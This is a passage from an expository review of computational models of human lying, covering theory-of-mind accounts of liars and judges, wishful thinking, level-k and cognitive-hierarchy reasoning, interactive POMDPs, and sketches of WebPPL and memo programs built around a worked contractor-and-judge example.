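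It is less clear what the cost of lying measures. Tan and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a dishonest win less than an honest one, or that the cost reflects the mental effort of evaluating a lie. Misjudging how believable a lie is could also contribute. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, found that senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable than their false ones. Most told the truth when they had to persuade someone, even with an incentive to lie, but most lied when they did not. In Bears and Tracks, participants who underestimated how readily the surveyor would believe a lie would appear to have a higher cost of lying. But such a misjudgment cannot explain their honesty in the six hopeless scenarios, where persuading the surveyor would have gained them nothing.

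### Whether people were modelling the surveyor's mind

The surveyor in this model ignores the company's motive to under-report. Applying the same shortcut to the contractor's case gives an acceptance rate of zero when the judge has the photograph and 0.795 when the judge does not, or 0.477 overall. Lying is then worth slightly less than admitting the fault, and the contractor lies 48 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in the calculation that included the judge's payoffs and a guess about the contractor's honesty. Tan and colleagues leave open whether judges expect liars to fit their lies to shared knowledge and neglect private knowledge.

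A more serious difficulty is that everything the surveyor privately knows is also true. The surveyor's section affects the company both by determining what the surveyor will believe and by adding dens to the total. A participant who thought only "there may be another den over there" would have a reason to report zero without considering the surveyor's beliefs. This simpler thought is enough in the scenarios that best separate the full model from the shared-knowledge version. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose a version in which the surveyor sees double and so believes there are twice as many dens or tracks as there are. Participants who were modelling the surveyor's mind would then have to plan around a false belief. *Lies are crafted to the audience* uses a related design, in which speakers' own beliefs differ from those they attribute to their audience.

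One of the model's predictions also failed. The more tracks the company sees, the more likely it is that the surveyor's section has a den, so the model predicts that people will report zero more often. Participants lied fairly consistently in these scenarios, but the number of tracks made no clear difference. Tracks are the company's main evidence about what the surveyor has found, so an inference about private knowledge should have been easiest to see here. People may have allowed for a den in the surveyor's section without changing their estimate of its probability between scenarios.

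### Telling judges what they want to hear

A liar often knows something about what the judge wants as well as what the judge knows. *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires* (Berke, Sterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people expect others to be wishful thinkers and exploit this by telling them what they want to hear. The paper's computational model of such a liar captured the pattern of people's lies in a new task, both for the group and for individuals. Berke's *Research* lists this work and the Bears and Tracks study as forerunners of a longer paper, *People tailor lies to what others know and want*, which is under review.

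The proposal requires that people attribute wishful thinking to others, which standard models of theory of mind do not allow. In those models, beliefs come from evidence, and desires affect only how a person acts on them. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017), in *So Good It Has to Be True*, tested whether people attribute wishful thinking. Forty participants watched a character called Josh play a game in which a marble falls through rows of pegs into one of two bins. They saw where the marble would drop and estimated how likely Josh thought it was to land in a given bin. Then a spinning wheel decided whether that bin would win or lose him a dollar, because a bet that Josh had chosen himself would have been evidence of what he already believed.

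Participants thought Josh would be more confident that the marble would land in that bin if he stood to win a dollar from it, and less confident if he stood to lose one. In the fitted statistical model, a possible win multiplied the odds they attributed to him by about 2.6, and a possible loss halved them. Another 40 participants played the game for real dollars, and the money had no detectable effect on their own estimates. So people attributed to Josh a bias that players in his position did not show. This mismatch matters a good deal for whether lies work, but hardly at all for predicting them, because a liar acts on what they think the judge is like.

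Augias and Barreto (2020), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, give a formula for a judge who really does think wishfully. The judge enjoys expecting a good outcome, but pays a psychological cost for moving away from what the evidence supports. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a constant ρ. The larger ρ is, the more cheaply the judge can hold a pleasant belief. For a judge who plans to take action a, the best compromise between pleasure and cost is the belief

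W(s) = P(s | r) × exp(ρ × U_J(a, s)) / Σ P(s′ | r) × exp(ρ × U_J(a, s′))

Here P(s | r) is the ordinary Bayesian belief, U_J(a, s) is the judge's payoff, and the sum runs over all states. The formula has the same form as softmax choice, but the exponential gives more weight to states with higher payoffs instead of actions with higher payoffs. When ρ is zero, the judge is an ordinary Bayesian. As ρ grows, the judge approaches certainty that the best possible state is the true one.

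Suppose the contractor's judge has bought the building, and so gains an extra amount g if it is sound, whether or not the judge accepts the report. The formula implies that a judge who always takes the preferred action in effect multiplies the odds that "no fault" is true by exp(ρ × g). If that factor is 2.6, as in the marble game, the judge accepts a denial whenever its true believability is above 0.28, while a judge with no stake in the building would need it to be above 0.5.

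With the noisy judge from before and no photographs, multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises the contractor's probability of lying only from 0.85 to 0.87 when 30 per cent of buildings have faults, because the judge was already accepting most denials. When 80 per cent of buildings have faults, the probability rises from 0.24 to 0.62. Wishful thinking helps the contractor most when the judge would otherwise doubt the lie. It doesn't help if the judge has seen the photograph, because odds of zero remain zero whatever the multiplier, so a liar who counts on the judge's hopes still has to consider what the judge may have seen.

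Wishful thinking can also work against someone trying to persuade. The sender in Augias and Barreto's model wants the receiver to take a particular action and commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, but does not lie. Wishful thinking reliably favours an action that has both the highest possible payoff and the payoff that varies most with the state. This helps a broker selling a risky investment but hurts a health agency promoting a preventive treatment, because the best outcome is to skip the treatment and stay well anyway. In one of their numerical examples, the risk of infection is either 10 or 90 per cent. Their formulas imply that a Bayesian would take the treatment once the probability that the risk was 90 per cent passed 0.27, while a wishful thinker with ρ = 2 would not do so until it passed 0.69.

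### When people exploit a judge's wishes

*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) tested whether people choose what to tell others based on what those others want. Senders learned the answer to a politically charged question, such as whether crime in the United States rose or fell under Trump, and sent another participant either the true answer or the false one. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more when the receiver rated their message as likely to be true, and others earned the same regardless of the rating.

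Senders could see how likely the receiver had thought each answer was beforehand, and often the receiver's political party. This let Thaler separate receivers' desires from their existing beliefs, which people often confuse because Republicans and Democrats usually start with different opinions about crime. When receivers had the same prior belief, senders paid for seeming truthful were 7.1 percentage points more likely to send the false answer if it suited the receiver's party than if the true answer did. Senders without this payment showed no such tendency, so a wish to please people does not explain the result. Paying senders for seeming truthful raised the overall rate of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third.

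Senders might instead have chosen the pleasing answer because they thought receivers expected people to slant messages against the receiver's party. A message that favoured the party would then seem more trustworthy, even to a receiver with no wishful thinking. Thaler ran a second experiment to rule this out. Receivers first gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be above or below the correct answer to a question. A computer then told them that the answer was higher, or that it was lower, and they rated how likely each message was to be true. Since the receiver had already called the two directions equally likely, a Bayesian had no reason to trust one message more than the other. Because the messages came from a computer, the receiver had no sender's motives to consider. Senders then chose which of the two messages to have rated. Senders paid according to the rating were 14.5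 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the true message did.

Most senders were also willing to pay to learn a receiver's party when the question was political, and they used the information to choose more false messages. Senders were right that receivers put more trust in messages that favoured their own side, but they overestimated how much more, so some of the pleasing falsehoods they chose were less believable than they expected. Receivers in the first experiment also erred, rating messages from senders with a reason to flatter them as no less truthful than the rest.

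## How many levels of reasoning people and models need

In the first turn of the contractor example, the judge guessed that contractors deny half of all faults, and the contractor responded by denying 85 per cent of them. A judge who foresees this gives "no fault" a 0.27 probability of being false, up from 0.18, and checks 13 per cent of denials, up from 7 per cent. The extra checking makes lying slightly less worthwhile, so the contractor denies 81 per cent of faults. Another turn gives 82 per cent. After that the rates hardly change, settling at 81.6 per cent for lying and 12.7 per cent for checking.

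An agent's level is the number of steps of "I think that you think" in its reasoning. A contractor who denies half of all faults without considering the judge is at level 0. The judge who responds to that contractor is at level 1, and the contractor who responds to that judge is at level 2, so each round of responses adds two levels. The model needs an assumption about how a level 0 agent behaves and a rule for stopping, either at a fixed level or when further levels change nothing.

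### Where the recursion starts

Oey and colleagues (2022) start from a judge who challenges reports at random. If the contractor's judge checks half of all reports this way, a lie is worth 0 on average, the same as an admission, so a contractor with softmax choice lies half the time. Starting from the guess of 0.50 is therefore equivalent to starting from this random judge and taking one step of reasoning.

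Honesty is another natural starting point. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth. A judge who assumes this would start by expecting no lies, and a cynical judge would start by expecting contractors to deny every fault. The table gives the probability that the contractor lies after one and two turns from each starting point, with an inverse temperature of 2.

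| Judge's starting guess | 30% have faults, first turn | 30%, second turn | 60% have faults, first turn | 60%, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors never lie | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| They deny half of all faults | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| They deny every fault | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

When 30 per cent of buildings have faults, the starting guess (level 0) has almost no effect by the second turn, but at 60 per cent it matters a great deal. A model that stops after one turn can predict anything from 32 to 87 per cent lying, depending on the guess, and the second turn reverses the order of the predictions. Anyone who stops the recursion early has to justify their choice of level 0, because the prediction may depend more on that choice than on the reasoning built on it.

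### When the reasoning goes in circles

The instability at 60 per cent is worse without noise, when both agents always take the better option. A judge who expects contractors to deny half of all faults accepts every denial, since 57 per cent of them would be true. The contractor therefore denies every fault. Now 60 per cent of denials are false, so the judge checks them all, and the contractor does better to admit every fault. But then every denial is true, so the judge goes back to accepting them and the contractor goes back to lying. The contractor alternates between always lying and never lying, however many levels the agents add.

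Softmax choice can stop the cycle if there is enough noise. At an inverse temperature of 2, the probability of lying goes 0.50, 0.64, 0.52, 0.62, 0.54, with each swing smaller than the last. After about eleven turns, it is within 0.01 of its final value of 0.57. The final probability of checking is 0.43. With less noise, above an inverse temperature of about 2.2, the swings no longer die out. At 5, the contractor ends up alternating between lying 99 per cent of the time and lying 2 per cent of the time.

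The cycle also depends on how deeply each agent assumes the other reasons. In level-k models, which economists use to describe how people play unfamiliar games, each player assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply. Oey and colleagues use a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player assumes the other could be at any lower level and weights those levels by a Poisson distribution. The contractor therefore expects a mixture of judges, some of whom check at random, and responds to their average behaviour.

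With an average level of 1.6 and an inverse temperature of 5, contractors from level 2 upwards lie between 87 and 91 per cent of the time, with no cycle. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites 1.6 as an estimate of people's average level. Oey and colleagues caution that researchers usually tune the average to make a model behave like people, without separately checking how deeply the opponents reason.

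### Equilibrium as an end to the recursion

The recursion can also end at a fixed point, where each agent responds to what the other actually does. Without noise, this fixed point is the Nash equilibrium of a signalling game. If 30 per cent of buildings have faults, the contractor always lies about them and the judge always accepts the denial. At 60 per cent, neither agent can settle on one action, so both randomize. The contractor lies just often enough to make the judge indifferent between accepting and checking. This requires as many false denials as true ones, so if q is the probability of lying about a fault, 0.6 × q = 0.4 and q = 2/3. The judge checks half of all denials, which makes the contractor indifferent between lying and admitting the fault.

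When the agents choose by softmax, economists call the fixed point a quantal response equilibrium. The contractor's numbers settled there at an inverse temperature of 2. At 5, the equilibrium still exists, with a probability of 0.64 for lying and 0.44 for checking, but agents who take turns responding to each other never reach it. As the inverse temperature rises further, the quantal response equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium.

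| Case | Nash: lies | Nash: checks | Quantal response: lies | Quantal response: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have faults | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 60% have faults | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 60% have faults, contractor loses 5 when caught | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The last row shows how to tell the two equilibria apart in data. In the Nash equilibrium, a heavier penalty makes the judge check less but doesn't change how often the contractor lies, because the lying rate depends only on what keeps the judge indifferent between checking and not checking. In the softmax equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces both checking and lying.

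In either equilibrium, individual lies succeed, but the judge is right about how often contractors lie, and nobody misunderstands the other side's strategy. Equilibrium is therefore an awkward description of deception between enemies, who have no reason to believe each other. The economist Vincent Crawford addressed this problem in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), using the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings as an example. He proposed that some players reason only a few steps ahead. A fully rational player can gain by lying to them, and the rational players on the other side have to account for their presence.

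In a version of the contractor example, 60 per cent of buildings have faults, some judges accept every report, and everyone else is fully rational. As long as no more than half of the judges are credulous, the others make up for them by checking more often. The overall checking rate stays at one half, the contractor still lies two thirds of the time, and the credulous judges do no worse than the rest. Once credulous judges are a majority, even constant checking by the others cannot keep the rate at one half. The contractor then denies every fault, and the credulous judges lose while the rational ones still come out ahead.

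### Beliefs about beliefs in repeated play

A contractor who will meet the same judge again also has to consider what the judge learns from each report. A standard way to model a single agent's decisions over time is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of its environment directly, so it keeps a belief about the state, updates that belief after each observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. The model specifies the probability of each new state, given the last state and action, and the probability of each observation.

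Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to several agents in 2005, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, an agent's beliefs cover the physical state s and the other agent's type θ. The type has two parts:

θ = (ψ, b)

Here ψ stands for the other agent's fixed characteristics, such as its payoffs and what it can observe, and b is its own belief. That belief may itself cover the first agent's type, and so on down to an agent that models nobody. If the physical state is already known, the update after seeing the other agent take action a is

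new belief in θ ∝ P(a | θ) × old belief in θ

The first agent must also work out how its own action has changed b, because the other agent is learning too. Chandra and colleagues note that the framework assumes agents cannot read or control each other's minds, so one agent can influence another's beliefs only through what the other observes. Solving such models takes a lot of computation because of the nesting, a difficulty that *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls the "curse of nested reasoning".

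Suppose the contractor will report on two buildings to the same judge. Each has a 0.6 chance of a fault, and the first one has a fault. The judge thinks the contractor is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who denies every fault. With an inverse temperature of 2, the judge would check 36 per cent of denials, so denying the first fault is worth 0.28. Admitting it gains nothing immediately but convinces the judge that the contractor is honest. Denying a fault in the second building is then worth 0.96, or 0.58 after allowing for the 0.6 chance that there is one.

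If the contractor denies the first fault and the judge accepts the denial, the judge grows suspicious and would check 53 per cent of later denials, so a second lie is not worth telling. The contractor does best to admit the first fault and deny the second. This works because the judge can imagine only two kinds of contractor, and both ignore the future, so neither would admit a fault to gain trust.

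### Deception at one depth and scepticism at the next

Alon and colleagues used an I-POMDP to study such plans in simulations of a buyer and a seller. The buyer can walk to an apple or an orange at opposite ends of a corridor, and walking reduces the buyer's payoff by the distance. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second round. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. The paper numbers its levels from −1, but the levels below start from 0 to match the contractor example.

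A level-0 buyer treats each round separately and goes to whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the distance. The level-1 seller assumes the buyer chooses this way. If the buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 and sets a price just below that.

The level-2 buyer plans around this inference. Suppose the apple is one step away and worthless to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 10. A level-0 buyer would usually take the orange. The level-2 buyer takes the apple at a small loss, so that the seller will underestimate how much the buyer wants the orange and charge less for it later. The buyer does this only to get the most from both rounds, since its payoffs don't reward deception itself.

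A level-3 seller expects this trick. When the apple is very close, the seller knows that the buyer would take it anyway, so it ignores the choice and prices the two fruits equally. A buyer who walks a long way for an apple still gives the seller useful evidence, because faking that preference would not be worth the walk. Alon and colleagues measured this scepticism by how much the seller's beliefs changed after it saw the buyer's choice. The level-3 seller's beliefs changed less than the level-1 seller's when the buyer chose the nearer fruit, and not at all when the trick required little walking.

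The level-4 buyer gains little from its extra depth of reasoning. It can find small ways to deceive the seller when the fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise it behaves much like the level-2 buyer, because the sceptical seller would overcharge it if it did anything else. Most of the strategic change in this game therefore happens between levels 1 and 3. The limits on values, distances and prices leave few opportunities for clever strategies, and Alon and colleagues suggest that a less constrained game might show stronger effects at level 4.

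### Reasoning too deeply

Reasoning more deeply can also be harmful if the other agent is simpler than expected. For example, someone waves to a friend in the street and gets no response. The friend may not have seen them, but a person who attributes too much reasoning to others may conclude that the friend chose to ignore them, or even arranged the meeting in order to ignore them. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, call this over-mentalising and simulate it in a bargaining game.

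The game has 12 rounds. In each, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. Some level-0 senders make random offers whatever the receiver does. Others start with almost nothing and raise the offer after a rejection, up to a limit. A level-1 receiver can usually tell the two kinds of sender apart from the first offer. It rejects low offers from the second kind to get higher ones, and accepts any offer it finds tolerable from the random kind, since rejecting it would not affect later offers.

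A level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which the other level-0 senders would hardly ever make, and then offers the minimum it can get away with. The receiver doesn't suspect a trick, because a random sender is as likely to make a run of identical low offers as any other particular sequence. A level-3 receiver recognizes the trick and pretends to be harder to please than it is, which can force better offers.

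That receiver does badly against simple senders. It suspects that a truly random sender may be pretending to be random, so it takes an average of five rounds to identify one, compared with two for the level-1 receiver. It also mistakes senders who start low for random ones, because a level-2 sender would not open that way, and it accepts their poor offers. Because it never rejects these offers, it never finds out that rejection would have brought better ones. Alon and colleagues ran each pairing with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

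They compare this to paranoia, in which people attribute hostile intentions to others and avoid situations that might prove them wrong. The simulations do reproduce a belief that prevents its own correction. But the most damaging error makes the receiver passive, whereas paranoia would suggest a receiver too suspicious to accept. The errors also depend on the strict level-k assumption that a level-3 receiver considers only level-2 and random senders. A receiver that allowed for every lower level, as in the cognitive hierarchy, could identify the simple senders correctly. The paper proposes an experiment in which people play against computer senders of different depths, but reports no human data of its own.

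### How a shallower agent can protect itself

A level-1 receiver cannot represent a level-2 sender, so Bayesian updating cannot lead it to the right explanation. It may still notice that something is wrong. For example, a judge who believes that contractors are always honest and that 60 per cent of buildings have faults should expect five denials in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. Five denials would therefore give the judge a reason to start checking, even without a theory of why a contractor would lie.

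Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, or Aleph-IPOMDP, add a defence of this kind to the receiver in the 12-round bargaining game. Without it, the level-2 sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected. The defence simulates the offers that each known type of sender might make and compares them with the real ones in two ways:

- It compresses the sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a sender who claims to be random but keeps repeating the same low offer stands out.
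- It compares the receiver's total earnings with the range of earnings it would expect from that type.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver rejects every further offer. Rejecting offers costs the receiver money too, but the sender knows the rule and so has a reason to avoid triggering it.

At one setting, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and make some of them larger. When it could no longer do this profitably, it made an offer that triggered the defence and ended the bargaining. However, the defence can lower the ratio while leaving both players with less money. Against a sender that would accept a tenth of the money, some settings hardly reduced the receiver's earnings and others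 cut them by more than half. A sender that required at least half took part only when the tests were lenient.

The other drawback is false alarms. When Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two tests, strict settings often led the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for an impostor and stop bargaining. No combination was best against every sender.

They also tested the defence in a zero-sum game in which only one player knew which of two payoff tables applied. A level-2 player who knew the table could bluff a level-1 opponent, but a level-3 opponent saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the defence, the level-2 player noticed that its opponent was behaving strangely and switched to the move with the best worst-case result, so both players scored 0. The player who reasons more deeply can still predict exactly when the defence will be triggered,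 so the defence limits that player's gains but doesn't make the two players equal.

### Whether two levels are enough

If people reason only 1.6 levels deep on average, models with four or five levels may seem to describe calculations nobody makes. Adding levels also requires much more computation, which is one reason earlier modellers often stopped at level 3.

Part of the reply is that shallow reasoning often gives nearly the same answer as deeper reasoning. When 30 per cent of buildings have faults, a level-2 contractor lies 85 per cent of the time, and unlimited further levels would lower this only to 82 per cent. In the buyer's game, deception needs level 2 and scepticism needs level 3. With an average of 1.6 levels, the Poisson distribution still puts 22 per cent of people at level 3 or above.

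People can also follow more levels than they usually produce. In the joke about the train to Pinsk, a listener who believes what he hears is at level 1, a liar who exploits this is at level 2, and a listener who disbelieves the liar is at level 3. Pavel, who tells the truth because he expects Trofim to disbelieve him, is at level 4, and Trofim, who sees through this, is at level 5. Most people get the joke when they hear it, which suggests that the usual limit comes more from effort and habit than from an inability to represent the beliefs involved.

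The objection has more force when 60 per cent of buildings have faults. A level-2 contractor then lies 64 per cent of the time and a level-4 contractor 52 per cent, and without noise each added turn of reasoning reverses the prediction completely. An average depth estimated in other games is little help in predicting what a particular contractor will do. Experience may matter more than depth in such cases. If the judge learns from past checks how often contractors deny faults, and the contractor learns how often judges check, they may end up near the equilibrium even if each reasons only one step ahead.

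## Writing the liar and the judge as a program

Each extra level of reasoning adds another model of an agent inside the existing ones. At level 4, the contractor models a judge who models a contractor who models a judge, and each has a separate view of the same building. Formulas need new symbols at every level, and these are easy to mix up. Cognitive scientists therefore often write such models as probabilistic programs, in which one agent's reasoning is a block of code inside another's.

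### A query inside a query

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman set out this method in 2014. Chen and Chang (2019), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, summarize its main idea as using programs that represent nested conditioning explicitly. The program represents each agent as a query, and an agent who models another agent as a query that contains another query.

The judge's belief about the building is a query, and a choice can be one too. In planning as inference, the program draws an action at random and then conditions on the goal being reached, so only actions that could have led to the goal remain. A softer version keeps every run but weights it. The command `factor(x)` multiplies a run's weight by exp(x), so drawing an option at random and then calling `factor` with β times its expected utility gives softmax choice.

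Here is the first turn of the contractor example in this style, for a contractor whose building has a fault. The code is an untested sketch, written in a simplified form of the language WebPPL similar to the one in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought* by Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum.

```
Infer({                                // contractor chooses a report
  r = uniformDraw(["fault", "no fault"]);
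  factor(2 * expectation(Infer({       // judge chooses a response
    a = uniformDraw(["accept", "check"]);
    factor(2 * expectation(Infer({     // judge's belief about the building
      s = flip(0.3) ? "fault" : "sound";
      condition(guessedReport(s) == "no fault");
      return judgePay(s, a);
    })));
    return pay(r, a);
  })));
  return r;
})
```

The innermost query computes the judge's belief about the building after hearing "no fault". `guessedReport` returns "no fault" every time for a sound building and half the time for a faulty one. The middle query uses that belief to compute the judge's chance of accepting, and the outer query uses that chance to compute the contractor's probability of lying, which is 0.848 as before. The code models only the judge's response to "no fault", which is enough because an admission is worth 0 to the contractor however the judge responds.

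A programmer would add two levels by having `guessedReport` run the contractor's whole query when the building has a fault. In practice, the programmer makes the contractor a function that calls the judge, which calls the contractor again, and a counter stops the recursion at a chosen depth.

WebPPL and its predecessor Church are universal languages, so they can express any computation, including models with any number of agents and levels of reasoning. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, use Church to argue that human knowledge is similarly flexible. People combine concepts to describe particular situations and attach degrees of belief to the result. On this view, a liar facing an unfamiliar judge can assemble a model of that judge from existing concepts.

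The weakness of the code above is that only the comments show who is thinking. WebPPL has random variables but no agents, so it handles `s`, `a` and `r` in the same way. The programmer has to remember that the judge imagines `s` and that the contractor controls `r` but not `a`.

### The statements of memo

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced memo in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* to make these models faster to run and less confusing to write. Each statement in memo begins with the name of the agent it concerns. *Probabilities & Bayes rule (in memo)*, an appendix to a textbook on language understanding, describes this separation of agents as crucial for keeping track of who knows what.

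| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a: chooses(x in D, wpp=e)` | Agent a picks x from the set D, with probability proportional to e |
| `a: knows(b.x)` | Agent a has access to the actual value of b's x |
| `a: thinks[ ... ]` | The statements in the brackets describe the world as a imagines it |
| `a: observes b.x is c.y` | Agent a learns that b's x equals c's y, and updates by Bayes' rule |
| `a: wants(g=e)` | Gives the name g to a quantity that a cares about |
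| `a[ e ]` | The value of the expression e from a's point of view |

`wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to". The `given` statement is for facts that nobody chooses, such as whether a wall is present. `Pr[...]` is a probability, and `E[...]` is an average over whatever the agent is unsure of.

The last row of the table allows questions about someone's state of mind. In an example from Chandra and colleagues' conference paper, Zoe wants to avoid Ali, who is at one of several bars. `Pr[b == Ali.b]` is the probability that they are in the same bar, and `Zoe[ Pr[b == Ali.b] ]` is the probability Zoe assigns to this, a measure of how worried she is. The two probabilities can differ if Zoe is wrong about how Ali picks a bar.

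Unlike `thinks`, the `wants` statement does not need a second imagined world, even though a desire concerns something that has not happened yet. The programmer only names the goal. memo then calculates the goal's expected value, written `EU[g]`, by working through the rest of the program, called its continuation, to find what each choice would lead to. *Conniving with Continuations*, a separate 2026 paper by Chandra, Saxe, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, covers this treatment of goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the design may explain why children attribute desires to others well before they attribute beliefs, because only beliefs require a model of the world inside the model of the world.

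### The contractor as a memo program

The program below expresses the same calculation as the nested query. It is an untested sketch in the syntax of Chandra and colleagues' published examples. Those examples write `observes` in three slightly different ways, and the sketch uses the form that accepts a fixed value.

```
building: given(s, such_that=(s == {FAULT}))
contractor: knows(building.s)
contractor: thinks[
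    judge: thinks[
        building: given(s' in State, wpp=prior(s')),
        contractor: knows(building.s'),
        contractor: chooses(r' in Report, wpp=guess(building.s', r'))
    ],
    judge: observes_that [contractor.r' == {NO_FAULT}],
    judge: chooses(a in Action, wpp=exp(2 * E[judge_pay(building.s', a)]))
]
contractor: chooses(r in Report, wpp=exp(2 * E[pay(building.s, r, judge.a)]))
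return Pr[contractor.r == {NO_FAULT}]
```

The sets `State`, `Report` and `Action` and the four functions are ordinary Python code outside the program. `prior` is the judge's prior, `guess` is the lying policy the judge assumes, and `judge_pay` and `pay` contain the payoffs, all with the same numbers as before. The memo language has no built-in concept of buildings or inspections.

The first line sets the true state of the building to faulty. The second gives the contractor access to that fact. Without the second line, the contractor could not use `building.s` when choosing a report.

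The outer `thinks` block contains the contractor's model of the judge, and the inner one contains this modelled judge's own model of the contractor. In the inner block, the building's state is `s'`, which has a fault with probability 0.3. The contractor that the judge imagines knows `s'` and reports on it according to `guess`. This contractor has the same name as the real one but may behave quite differently.

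After the inner block closes, the judge hears "no fault" and updates. The judge then chooses whether to accept or check. The `E` in that line averages over `s'`, because the judge is still unsure about the building.

The last choice is outside both blocks, so the real contractor makes it. Here `E` averages over `judge.a`, the response the contractor expects from the judge. The final line computes the probability of a lie. The table lists each variable with the values derived from the earlier arithmetic.

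| Variable | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `building.s` | The actual state, which the contractor knows | Fault |
| `building.s'` | The judge's belief about the building, as the contractor imagines it | Fault with probability 0.3 before the report, 0.176 after |
| `contractor.r'` | The report that the imagined judge hears | "No fault" |
| `judge.a` | The response that the contractor expects | Accept with probability 0.930 |
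| `contractor.r` | The contractor's actual report | "No fault" with probability 0.848 |

### Keeping a false belief apart from the facts

The program's first line gives the building a fault, while the judge thinks the building is probably sound. The program contains no contradiction because `s` and `s'` are separate variables. A false belief in memo is a `thinks` block whose contents differ from the statements outside it. In Chandra and colleagues' example, Ali chooses a nearby bar while Zoe thinks he chooses a cheap one. If she goes looking for him, memo computes her choice from her beliefs about Ali.

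The contractor can also be wrong about the judge. Every statement about the judge in the sketch is inside the contractor's `thinks` block, so the program contains only the judge the contractor imagines. To find out whether the lie succeeds, a programmer would add a second judge outside the block, who hears the real report. Suppose this judge has seen a photograph of the fault, a possibility the contractor has not considered. The contractor still lies 85 per cent of the time, since the contractor's reasoning has not changed, but the real judge accepts the denial less than 2 per cent of the time.

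Tan and colleagues' proposed experiment with a surveyor who sees double would need the same separation. The real number of bear dens, the number the surveyor believes there are, and the number the company thinks the surveyor believes there are could all differ. In a language without agents, the programmer would have to track the three separately by hand.

### Choosing what one cannot control

Chandra and colleagues show how easily a programmer can mix up such variables. Suppose Zoe now wants to find Ali, which is worth 10 to her. An obvious WebPPL program samples a bar for Ali, weighted by his preferences, then samples a bar for Zoe, and uses `factor` to add 10 whenever the two bars match. The program runs without errors and predicts that they will almost certainly meet, even though Zoe doesn't know which bar Ali has chosen.

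A case with two bars shows where this goes wrong. Ali goes to the near bar with probability 0.7 and to the far one with probability 0.3. Zoe's expected utility is therefore 7 for the near bar and 3 for the far one, so with an inverse temperature of 1 she goes to the near bar 98 per cent of the time, and they meet 69 per cent of the time. In the faulty program, each run in which they meet gets a weight of exp(10), about 22,000 times the weight of a run in which they don't. The program predicts that they meet more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and that Zoe goes to the near bar only 70 per cent of the time, because she goes wherever Ali is.

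The error can also change what Ali does. If Zoe can only get into the near bar, the faulty program raises the probability that Ali is there from 0.7 to almost 1, as if her wish had influenced his choice. In their 2025 conference paper, Chandra and colleagues describe this as one agent having "mind control" over another, and report that even experienced programmers often make the mistake.

A model of lying is an easy place to make it, because the liar wants something from the judge. The faulty version of the contractor draws the judge's response in the same query as the report:

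```
Infer({
  r = uniformDraw(["fault", "no fault"]);
  a = sample(judgeResponse);
  factor(2 * pay(r, a));
  return r;
})
```

This looks reasonable, and it is shorter than the correct version. But it favours runs in which the judge accepts the lie, so the contractor in effect chooses to have the judge fooled. The correct program gives a report r the weight

exp(β × Σ P_J(a | r) × U_L(a, r, s))

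while the faulty one gives it

Σ P_J(a | r) × exp(β × U_L(a, r, s))

The first weight is the exponential of the average payoff. The second is the average of the exponentials, so good outcomes count for far more than bad ones. The second weight is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only when the payoff is certain. An honest admission always has a payoff of 0, so the error raises the weight on lying but not the weight on honesty.

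The size of the error depends on how risky the lie is. The table shows the faulty program applied to the case where the judge may have a photograph of the fault.

| Chance that the judge has proof | Contractor lies: correct | Contractor lies: faulty | Lies accepted: correct | Lies accepted: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

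A researcher who looked only at the lying rate would probably not notice anything wrong in the first row. When the chance of proof is 0.4, the faulty contractor lies far too often. If the query also returns whether the judge has the photograph, the results show that the judge has it in only about 2 per cent of the cases in which the contractor lies. The contractor's wish to get away with the lie has made the photograph much less likely to exist. With a higher inverse temperature, this contractor would lie however small the chance of success.

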